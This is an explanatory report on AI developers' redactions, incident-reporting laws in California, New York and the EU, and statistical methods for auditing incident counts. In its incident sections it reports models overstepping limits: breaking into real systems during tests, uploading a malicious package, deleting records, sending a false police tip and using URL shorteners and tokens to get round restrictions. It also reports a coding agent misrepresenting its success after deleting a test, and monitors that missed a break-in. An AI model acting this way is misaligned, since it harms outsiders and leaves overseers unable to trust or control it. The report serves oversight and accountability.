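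That list makes these redactions much less harmful than undisclosed ones, because readers know what sort of evidence is missing and that it mattered to the conclusion. They still have to trust METR's judgement about what the evidence means, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR had planned to examine how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The cancellation is public because METR reported it. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator more worried about access might not have mentioned the cancelled check.

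### Anthropic's reasons

Five days before METR published its October review, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it does not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its answer is to give outside evaluators deep access and let them publish their conclusions and whatever evidence they can.

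After METR's November assessment, Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, Sam McCandlish, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Brinsa, citing the Associated Press, reports that McCandlish defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. In neither statement was McCandlish replying to METR's October comments on monitoring.

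The risk of helping competitors is a strong reason to withhold training methods. If Anthropic has found a method that speeds up progress, publishing it could speed up the whole industry, which would be bad for safety as well as for Anthropic's profits. That risk is a much weaker reason to withhold a single figure like 1.97. A competitor would learn from it that fast progress is possible, but Anthropic had already said in the public report that AI was making research significantly faster. Similarly, security is a good reason to withhold a step-by-step account of how a model evaded monitoring, but Anthropic could publish the number of such cases without revealing the method.

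In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that readers don't have to take their judgement on trust. If an evaluator publishes only a verdict, outsiders cannot tell a competent investigation from an overly friendly one. Cotra also thinks that developers mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, and that these often lack the detail a competitor would need to copy a method. Secrecy therefore slows the spread of both good safeguards and faster training methods.

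Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. METR itself did not share its prompts or code when it investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face.

### What California's law requires

SB 53 sets rules for redaction, but only for documents that developers publish to comply with it. A large developer must publish a transparency report or a system card for each new model. It must also publish and follow a framework that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it uses only internally. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

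California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) allows a developer to redact what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

Because developers must keep the full text, an investigator can later compare it with the public version. The FBI had no comparable record of its filter searches. California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But the statute does not require anyone outside the company to read the full text before publication, and the developer does not have to say whether the missing material would have changed a reader's conclusion. A developer could satisfy the law by writing "We removed details of our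 monitoring to protect cybersecurity," whether those details were reassuring or alarming.

The redaction rules largely do not cover unreported tests. The law requires a large developer to summarise the assessments of catastrophic risk that it carries out under its own framework. But the developer writes that framework, and it can condense several tests into a sentence without marking anything as redacted. The law also defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, so the developer may not have to report a test that reveals a smaller problem.

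SB 53 does not require public risk reports, so its rules on explaining redactions may not apply to Anthropic's. Anthropic has its own policy on what it may redact from these reports, and the August edition includes a section on changes to that policy.

Another part of the law could apply. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even in documents they did not have to publish. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. Anthropic would have a good defence for calling the misalignment risk low, since METR read the full version and agreed. A case would be harder to judge if every published sentence were true but the redactions left readers with too favourable a picture.

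### What transparency scores measure

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Bommasani and other researchers, is the best-known attempt to compare developers' openness. The 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator satisfied. The indicators cover how a company builds its flagship model, what the model can do, and how people use it after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14.

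The researchers introduced new indicators in 2025 and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall in the average does not necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. The FBI's totals from before and after its switch to unique search terms are hard to compare for much the same reason.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. Partnership on AI's 2026 review of 13 organisations used different methods and also found a shortage of information about impact, which makes that finding more credible than if only one review had reported it.

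An index like this is good at finding subjects on which a company publishes nothing. But it awards points for disclosure regardless of how much the information would help a reader notice a problem. A developer could earn several points for describing its training data and energy use, which it could do equally well whether its models were safe or dangerous. It might earn only one point for publishing the share of misbehaviour its monitors miss, although that figure could completely change a reader's view of the risk.

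IBM's high score is therefore good evidence that IBM explains how it builds its models, but hardly any evidence about whether its safeguards work. A score also can't reflect what a developer removed from a document. Anthropic's August report has a long appendix on monitoring, which would presumably earn Anthropic points on an index that scores developers on whether they describe their monitoring. But METR needed the withheld examples to see that the monitoring was weaker than it looked.

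Cotra argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are "far too high-level and imprecise" to verify or disprove. If that is right, a developer could publish many more such claims without giving outsiders anything to check. Scores would be more useful if they gave extra weight to figures that a developer with a serious problem would struggle to publish honestly. Someone would have to choose those figures, so the scores would be more open to dispute than a count of indicators.

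### Testing released models

Outsiders can test a released AI model by giving it tasks and trying to get harmful answers out of it, then compare the results with the developer's claims. By contrast, nobody outside the government can search Section 702 data to see what the FBI's systems return.

In its February risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research was very low. In its May 2026 review, METR said it thought the argument had serious flaws. The staff survey had problems, and Anthropic had not considered that AI might speed up research a great deal before automating it completely. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the evidence in the report.

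But Anthropic had released Opus 4.6, and METR had tested it. One of METR's measures is a model's time horizon, which rates the difficulty of the software tasks the model can complete by how long they take a skilled person. The results suggested that Opus 4.6 could not do research on its own in key areas. There were also no public reports of anyone using it to automate a whole field, which would have been hard to keep quiet with so many users. METR therefore accepted Anthropic's conclusion while calling the evidence in the report inadequate.

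Outsiders can learn much more from such tests about a model's abilities than about its developer's safeguards. They can find out whether a model writes working malware, but not whether Anthropic's internal monitoring would detect the model sabotaging the company's code. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its own report, and outside testers face the same problem.

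Outsiders can't test models that a developer keeps to itself. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so the public could only compare Anthropic's claims about that model with the company's other claims. Even METR, which spent eleven weeks at the company, relied on records and interviews. It did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models.

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving METR staff access similar to its own employees'. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, and that Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In the article, Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, says that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Anyone who doubts METR's result on a released model can easily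 repeat the test, but only people to whom the developer has given access can repeat a test on an internal model.

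## Counts of AI safety incidents

Outside testers can find out what a released model can do, but not what it has already done inside the company that built it. The public usually learns about that only if the developer reports it. On 18 July 2026, during an automated test at Anthropic, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on a Philadelphia police website and claimed it might have information about an unsolved murder. The police found out 81 days later, when Anthropic told them.

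An event like this enters an official count only if someone notices it, traces it to a model and decides that it fits the legal definition. The developer then has to file a report, and an official has to review it. The false tip almost went unnoticed. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police later found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them. Anthropic did not discover it until 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Even after its discovery, the tip would probably not have counted under California's law.

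### How California defines and counts an incident

Under SB 53, any of four things is a critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
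4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

The second and fourth depend on the law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk. The definition requires a danger of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the model must contribute to it in one of three ways. The model could give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It could carry out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Or it could evade the control of its developer or user. ETO AGORA's copy of the law also lists exclusions, such as harm from information publicly available elsewhere.

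If a foreign intelligence service copied a developer's most capable model, the first definition would not apply until somebody was hurt. Only the fourth definition can cover an event that has harmed nobody, so it is the only one under which a report could give warning before any harm occurs. It also requires the most judgement, because the developer has to decide whether its model was deceptive and how much the behaviour adds to the risk of a catastrophe.

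The 15-day deadline for reporting to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) and the 24-hour deadline for emergencies both start when the developer discovers the incident or the danger, so a report can be on time even if the incident happened a year earlier.

According to the text of the law on CounselStack, a legal database, the reporting form only has to ask for four things: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. It does not have to ask when or how the developer discovered the incident. Cal OES could estimate how long the incident went unnoticed by subtracting the incident date from the filing date. If the developer filed on time, this estimate would be at most 15 days too long.

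Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) stay confidential, so the public will have to rely on the office's anonymised annual report, due from 1 January 2027. That report covers only incidents that Cal OES has reviewed. The office must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public. The annual report must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

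In August 2026, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* listed the January deadline but no filing, and Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page linked to a confidential reporting portal but gave no figures. The law does not say which totals the report must contain, so Cal OES could comply by reporting little more than a single number.

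Annual counts of AI safety incidents will be small, and small counts vary a lot by chance. If incidents happened at random at an average rate of three a year, the count would be zero in about one year in 20, even if every incident were detected. With an average of four a year, the count would be eight or more about as often.

### What a total of four would hide

In September 2026, Anthropic published an analysis of four incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must retrieve a secret from a simulated network. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

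| Model | What it did | Test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public source of Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | 4 |
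| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts, then stopped when it realised they were real | 1 |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | 1 |

If Cal OES published only "four incidents", readers would not know that one model had stopped by itself while another had spread malicious software to strangers' computers. They might think that four developers had each lost control of a model, when the incidents involved four different models from one developer, Anthropic, in tests all built by one outside partner. They also would not know to ask Anthropic about that partner.

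The number of incidents depends on the counting unit. Anthropic counted four runs against the same company as one incident, but it could have counted each of the seven runs separately. It could also have counted all seven as a single incident, because the same partner had left internet access open every time.

Anthropic also left out a fifth case, which it planned to analyse separately. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, had already reported it on 4 August. Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs of a hacking test, and these affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. Because AISI gave the number of runs, readers can calculate that the model overstepped in 21% of them, which they could not do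 from a count of one incident or nine.

A total also doesn't show how long the incidents went unnoticed. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic began searching its records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents, the earliest from April. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a set of transcripts that its search had missed. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

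Even the developer's view of an incident can change after the reporting deadline. On 30 July, Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. By 9 September, Anthropic had concluded that Claude's reasoning was biased towards that belief and that its behaviour was reckless. Anthropic was most concerned about Mythos 5, which often kept attacking even when researchers gave it clearer evidence that the network was real. SB 53 allows, but does not require, a developer to amend a report when it learns more.

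### New York and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In the New York State Senate's copy of the bill, the definition of a critical safety incident has the same four parts as California's, but developers have much less time to report. They must do so within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has.

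Bloomberg Government's *New York's RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* calls the differences between the two laws modest. That is about right for readers of the published totals, since New York also keeps individual reports confidential and will publish anonymised, aggregated information starting in 2028. Its annual report must also include any changes to the law that the office recommends.

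The reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The office got its first full-time employee in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November it opened the portal where large developers must register. The attorney general set up a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). A large developer that fails to report an incident risks a fine of up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

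The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers more kinds of event. Developers can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents. Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for a breach of fundamental-rights law or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

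| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Four kinds of incident, three of which require harm | The same four kinds | Deaths and several kinds of serious harm, including cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines or reasonably believes that an incident occurred | 2 to 15 days after the developer learns of its model's involvement |
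| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Published information | Anonymised annual report from 2027 | Anonymised annual report from 2028 | The code requires no public count |

European officials should also receive more detail about each event, though the public may see none of it. Under the code, a developer is expected to report the start and end dates, the people affected, the chain of events and an analysis of the cause, and it must send updates until it has resolved the incident.

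Readers will not be able to add the two American totals, because a developer has to report the same event to both states. Once officials have removed the names, readers cannot tell whether one incident in each report is the same event or two different ones. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange the confidential reports through an existing platform for financial regulators. Officials could then recognise duplicates and publish a combined total without identifying any developer.

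An incident could also be missing from California's total because the developer reported it to the federal government instead. California and New York both let their offices accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule in place of state reporting. New York would still require a copy of each federal report, but SB 53 does not. If California approved a federal rule, Cal OES might have to request the reports from the federal government to keep its count complete.

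### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic made the Philadelphia tip public on 9 October 2026 in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The report groups the unintended actions into four categories: running commands on a server through a software flaw, submitting sensitive forms, getting round restrictions on data, and using URL shorteners to evade the limits of Claude's web-browsing tool.

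Press coverage describes five individual cases from the first three categories. The fourth must contain at least one more, so the total is at least six:

- Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the false tip. Its task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages. Anthropic had told it not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms.
- A Claude model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped before that step.
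- Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool on a university's website. It found a flaw in another script there and used it to run commands on the server.
- Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings of a local government's property map and used them to query the server directly.
- Claude Mythos 5 took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and used it to get data without paying the fee.
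- At least one model used URL shorteners to get round the limits of its browsing tool.

Anthropic did not name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies involved. It considers these cases much less severe than the earlier break-ins and says they had "minimal real-world impact".

By this time, Anthropic had searched far more widely than in July. After finding the fourth break-in, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests that had nothing to do with hacking. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The scan found the four break-ins again and no others "of similar or worse severity". That wording does not rule out less serious cases like the ones Anthropic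 disclosed a month later. Anthropic discovered the Philadelphia tip 19 days after publishing the results.

The same search can produce very different totals depending on how serious an incident must be for the developer to count it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, published on 31 August, reported that models had exploited several misconfigured test environments without compromising any outside system. A count of incidents that harmed outsiders would exclude these cases, but an engineer trying to prevent the next break-in would want to know about them.

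After the October cases, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches this behaviour. It also built software that blocked every described case in testing, and moved some public tests offline. It began moving its internal agents to centrally managed systems and started changing how it trains its models.

Anthropic reported these cases voluntarily, and California would probably have counted none of them. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below a billion dollars, so only the fourth definition could apply. The case involving URL shorteners comes closest to meeting it, because a model used them to get around a limit its developer had set. But the model would also need to have deceived Anthropic in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe.

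Another reason the Philadelphia tip might fall outside the mandatory rules is that they cover only models above SB 53's computing threshold, and the Haiku models are Anthropic's smallest. California encourages, but does not require, developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

New York's law was not in force in 2026, but its definition would have given the same results. The EU code is more likely to cover the earlier break-ins:

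| Case | California and New York definitions | EU code |
|---|---|---|
| False police tip | No | Probably not |
| Commands on a university server | No | Possibly, if the breach was serious |
| Tokens used to reach restricted data | No | Probably not |
| URL shorteners | Probably not | No |
| Malicious package from Mythos 5 | Probably not | Probably |
| Data theft and deletion by Opus 4.7 | No | Probably |

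These judgements are based on the wording of the rules, and a regulator could disagree. The Mythos 5 case is the most open to dispute under the American laws. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight, but it found weak evidence that the model's statements about being in a simulation did not match its internal state. If a regulator decided that Mythos 5 had misled Anthropic on purpose, it could try to apply the fourth definition. In Europe, Anthropic could argue that the code does not cover attacks on targets outside the EU.

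Cal OES could therefore report zero incidents for a year in which Anthropic alone described at least 11: four break-ins, the AISI case and six or more in October. A zero would be likely whether or not models had repeatedly broken into real systems, so the likelihood ratio L for such break-ins would be close to one. The report would be better evidence that there had been no deaths or other very large harms.

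### Why a careful developer can look worse

A developer that searches more thoroughly will usually report more incidents. Suppose one developer has 10 incidents in a year and finds and reports 8, while another has 40 and finds and reports 4. A ranking by reported incidents would rate the second developer as twice as safe, although it had four times as many incidents.

Anthropic's count of known break-ins by Claude rose in 2026 as the company discovered past incidents. It knew of none before July, three after its first search, and four after it found transcripts that had been missing. The fourth had happened in January, before the other three, so the increase did not mean that Claude was breaking in more often.

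Incident counts also can't show which company's models misbehave least. Bot Mutiny, citing The Verge, reports that Google's Gemini guessed login details for the websites of three real companies during a security test in May 2026. Google did not disclose this until The Wall Street Journal approached it, and said that the model had stopped each time. OpenAI published six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune. Ranked by these disclosures, Google would come out best and Anthropic worst, but that could be because Gemini misbehaves less, or because Google looked less or published less of what it found.

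Disclosure also attracts bad publicity. Moon (2026) covered the October report under the headline *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites*. Philadelphia's police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". They had good reason to complain, but if Anthropic had never looked for incidents, the police would still not know that a machine had written the tip and would not have criticised the company.

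The state laws do little to correct this incentive. A developer can be fined for reporting a known incident late, but it misses no deadline if it never discovers the incident. However, New York requires large developers to publish how they identify incidents, and it can fine them for not following those procedures, for example by skipping a promised search. The possibility of a fine gives developers a reason to promise very little in their procedures.

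Secrecy has drawbacks too, however. Google ended up with a news story about both the incident and the company's silence. Anthropic evidently thinks openness is worth the publicity, since it is setting up a regular process for publishing such findings, with criteria for what it reports and when. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI oversight lab, called the October disclosure encouraging but said it underlined the need for independent verification.

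A narrow definition of an incident penalises developers less for good detection. Relatives, doctors and the police notice when someone dies, whether or not a developer searches its records, although they may not realise that an AI model was involved. California's total should therefore depend less on how carefully developers look for incidents than a count of every unauthorised action would. However, the total will usually be close to zero and provide little information about near misses, which are more common and could give earlier warning.

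Readers can interpret a wider count more fairly if they know how thoroughly the developer searched. Anthropic's finding of no further severe cases in 481 million transcripts is much better evidence than a zero from a developer that has checked nothing. The quality of the search also matters, because a developer could run monitors on a billion transcripts and still miss the worst case. Anthropic tested a newer set of monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, on the main break-ins. The monitors would have missed the break-in by Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led them to treat the network as simulated.

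### Databases built from news reports

Several public databases collect incidents without relying on reports from developers. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, gather news reports and group those about the same event under one entry. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that uses software to find and sort news articles about AI incidents. Smaller trackers, such as Bot Mutiny's list of incidents involving OpenAI's agents, follow a single topic.

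These databases include much of the detail that the state reports will remove. An entry usually names the developer, gives a date and links to the evidence, so readers can check it and recognise duplicates. Editors can also include events far below California's threshold. The Philadelphia tip and Gemini's guessed passwords would qualify for most of these databases.

But the databases can include only what somebody has made public. No journalist could have written about the false tip in August, because neither the police nor Anthropic knew about it. For events inside a developer's own systems, the databases depend mostly on the same companies that file the official reports, plus the occasional leak or outside evaluator. They also have no denominator, because news articles don't include the number of conversations or test runs that went without trouble.

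Incident counts also depend on news coverage. A mistake by a famous chatbot may produce dozens of articles, while a similar failure in a little-known company's software produces none. If more journalists start to cover AI, the number of entries can rise even when the number of incidents does not. Software that sorts articles may also split one event into several entries or merge two similar events into one.

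The databases are more useful for finding gaps in an official report than for measuring how often incidents happen. If a database had a well-documented death from a frontier model that escaped its developer's control, and Cal OES reported zero incidents for that year, readers would know that the official count had missed it. But if Cal OES reported four incidents, readers could not tell whether the death was among them.

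## Testing whether a count is complete

A well-documented death missing from an official report would prove the count incomplete, but it wouldn't show how many events the report had missed. Auditors can estimate that number in three ways. They can check a random sample of activity to estimate p in the chain formula, the share of activity that breaks the rules. They can plant harmless test cases to estimate d, the detection rate. Or they can compare two lists compiled by different people to estimate the number of actual events directly.

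### Random samples

Suppose an auditor draws 300 of a developer's records at random and finds no violations. If 1% of all records contained a violation, a clean sample of 300 would come up only about 5% of the time (0.99^300 ≈ 0.049). The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit for a clean sample of n records is roughly

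3 / n

The 3 comes from solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 for p, since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

A rate below 1% can still mean many events. Suppose a developer's AI agents complete a million tasks in a year, and the developer reports 1,000 incidents. An auditor checks 300 of the 999,000 tasks that the developer did not flag and finds nothing wrong. This shows only that the developer missed fewer than about 10,000 incidents, which is ten times the published count. To lower that limit to 100, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 unflagged tasks and find nothing wrong in any of them.

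Smaller totals are easier to check. The FBI counted 7,413 query terms in 2025. If a random sample of 300 had all been lawful, probably no more than about 70 of the 7,413 would have been unlawful.

The rule assumes that the auditor recognises every violation in the sample. An auditor who recognises only half of them has to double the limit, from 1% to 2%. The rule also assumes that the records are a random sample. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent claimed to have converted a set of tests after deleting a test it had failed to convert. In a random sample of that size, chance would shift the result by only about 0.3 percentage points either way. But these sessions came from a public dataset and from the staff of Transluce,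 the lab where Zhang works. Typical customers may use other models for other tasks, and a larger sample from the same two sources would not correct for that.

The surveillance court has already ordered random sampling. In April 2025 it approved the NSA's and CIA's amended procedures for the new collection on drug trafficking. According to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, the court also required the agencies to report quarterly statistics on how they search for and share information about Americans in that collection. With the statistics, the agencies must send random samples of the searches, including the written justifications and results.

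The court had a particular reason to watch this collection closely: it thought a collection this broad was far more likely to bring in large amounts of information about Americans that the agencies could not treat as foreign intelligence. The law allows them to do so only if the information is necessary for protecting the country, not merely related to that purpose.

The samples let the court check things it can't check from the statistics. An analyst might justify a search as a way to trace a smuggling route, and the results might be mostly an American's messages to relatives. A quarterly total would count that search like any other, but a judge who saw the justification next to the results could ask about it. The court could also combine samples from several quarters. If the agencies sent 75 searches a quarter and all were proper, the court could conclude after a year that fewer than about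 1% of all searches were improper, provided that the agencies hadn't changed how they searched during that year. The public doesn't get the same assurance, because the samples go to a court that sits in secret.

### Planted cases

Random sampling takes a lot of work when violations are rare. An auditor can instead mix harmless test cases into ordinary traffic and count how many the developer catches. If it catches 40 out of 100, its detection rate is about 40%, and a published count of 1,000 implies

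1,000 / 0.40 = 2,500 actual events

With only 100 test cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 50%, so the actual number of events could be roughly 2,000 to 3,200.

This calculation assumes that none of the 1,000 events in the count is a false alarm. It also assumes that the test cases are as hard to detect as real violations, which is more doubtful. People who plan a crime usually take more care to avoid detection than a tester who has to write 100 cases. If the developer catches only 20% of real violations, the 1,000 it counted came from a total of 5,000.

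The mix of test cases matters too. Suppose users attempt 1,000 crude scams, of which the developer catches 95%, and 1,000 skilled intrusions, of which it catches 5%. It reports 1,000 violations. An auditor who plants 90 scams and 10 intrusions would see the developer catch about 86 of them and would estimate 1,160 violations, when there were really 2,000. Separate estimates for each type would give the right answer:

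950 / 0.95 + 50 / 0.05 = 2,000

But ten planted intrusions are too few to measure a detection rate of 5%. The developer would most likely catch none of them, and the auditor could not divide by a measured rate of zero. Auditors therefore need to plant many more cases of the types that are hardest to detect, which are also the hardest to imitate.

The developer's reviewers must not know which cases are planted, and someone has to subtract those cases from the published total. Some tests also need substitute material. For example, an auditor cannot upload child abuse images to test a filter, but could add the digital fingerprint of a harmless photograph to the filter's list and then upload that photograph. The developer would need to stop the resulting report before it reached the police. This would test the matching software, but not a classifier that looks for new material.

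Planted cases have one big advantage over random samples, which is that nobody has to read the conversations of innocent users.

### Two independent lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them and checking how many of a second catch carry the mark. The same method works for incidents if two groups record them separately. Suppose a developer logs 200 incidents, outsiders log 50, and 10 appear on both lists. The developer found 10 of the outsiders' 50, or 20%. If it found 20% of all incidents, its 200 represent a total of

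200 × 50 / 10 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 240 different incidents, so about 760 are on neither. The estimate is rough because only ten incidents are on both lists. Allowing for chance alone, the true total could be anywhere from about 600 to 1,800.

The method also assumes that an incident on one list is no more or less likely than any other to be on the other list. Real lists often break this assumption. In the following examples, there are always 1,000 incidents, and the two lists always have 200 and 50 entries:

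| Relationship between the lists | Incidents on both | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10 | 1,000 |
| Both favour conspicuous incidents | 30 | 333 |
| Each favours incidents the other tends to miss | 2 | 5,000 |

In the second row, 100 of the incidents are conspicuous and 900 are obscure. The developer logs 80 of the conspicuous incidents and the outsiders log 35, with 28 on both lists. Of the obscure incidents, the developer logs 120 and the outsiders log 15, with 2 on both lists. The conspicuous incidents make the overlap too large and the estimate too small. Estimating the two groups separately gives the correct totals of 100 and 900.

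This kind of error is probably the most common with AI incidents, because a spectacular failure attracts both the developer's investigators and the press. Outsiders also copy from developers. If the outsiders in the first row added 50 incidents from the developer's own announcements, the overlap would grow to 60, and the estimate would fall from 1,000 to 333. Anyone using a public database for this purpose should first remove entries that began with the developer's disclosure.

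The third row could occur if half of the 1,000 incidents happened inside the company. The developer logs 180 of those 500 but only 20 of the 500 that happen in public, while outsiders log 50 public incidents and no internal ones. Using only the public incidents gives 20 × 50 / 2 = 500, which is correct. The number of internal incidents is still unknown because outsiders have no chance of seeing any.

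In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that the AI Incident Database and similar projects covered only tangible harms from AI systems already in use, and did not track near misses. A developer's log might consist mostly of near misses in internal tests. Before comparing the log with one of these databases, an auditor would have to limit both to the kinds of event that both could have contained.

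The auditor must also be able to tell when two entries describe the same event, which readers of the anonymised state reports cannot do. California's Office of Emergency Services could, because it receives incident reports from members of the public as well as from developers. But it will probably have too few reports for a reliable estimate. If developers reported four incidents and the public three, with one in common, the estimated total would be 12. With two in common it would be six, and with none there would be no estimate.

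### Activity that nobody logged

An auditor who works only from a developer's records can't sample what the developer never logged. Suppose the developer's agents carry out another 100,000 tasks on a system that keeps no log, and 5% of them go wrong. No sample of the developer's records, however large, could include any of those 5,000 incidents. Reading every record doesn't remove this limit, as the Department of Justice found with the FBI's participants filter.

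A legal duty to keep records doesn't remove this limit. The Oversight Board notes that the agencies' procedures must include a technical way to record every search term that identifies an American. The FBI was under this duty in 2024, when its system was still failing to record filter searches.

Planted cases can reveal missing records only if the tester acts as an ordinary user would. If an auditor had used the FBI's filter to look up an invented American, the search would not have appeared in the log, and the auditor would have quickly discovered the gap. Inserting a fake entry directly into the log would not have revealed it. Even the first test requires someone to think of trying the filter, and apparently nobody did for about ten years.

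Auditors can also compare the logs with a total from another source. Companies measure how much computing power they use because it is expensive. If the logs account for only 900 of the 1,000 hours a computer cluster ran, the auditor knows that 100 hours are missing without having to guess which system failed to record them. This would not have worked for the FBI's filter, because sorting a list of messages takes almost no computing power.

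AI developers have gaps of this kind too. In 2026, outside testers found that part of OpenAI's internal activity was unmonitored (Rein and Kaufman, 2026, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*).

### Auditors under the White House accord

Outsiders can compile their own list of incidents and plant some test cases as ordinary customers, but they need the developer's cooperation to draw a random sample or test internal monitoring. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX promised to cooperate with outside auditors by signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI).

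*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord calls for an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether a company's safety controls work, including those meant to keep models from breaking into other people's systems. A committee of independent board members receives the auditor's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

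Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies later agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December. They set no date for finishing the audits. They also have until 31 January 2027 to put in place minimum internal standards for their technical controls, so an auditor who started on 31 December might have no standard to test against for the first month.

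The accord creates no legal duties, although Trump called it morally binding. Mascellino's summary of the two-page document mentions reports to the board but none to the public, and it includes no rules on what auditors may see or who pays them. The companies have agreed to "hire" auditors, so they will presumably pay most of them. The other terms depend on what each company negotiates.

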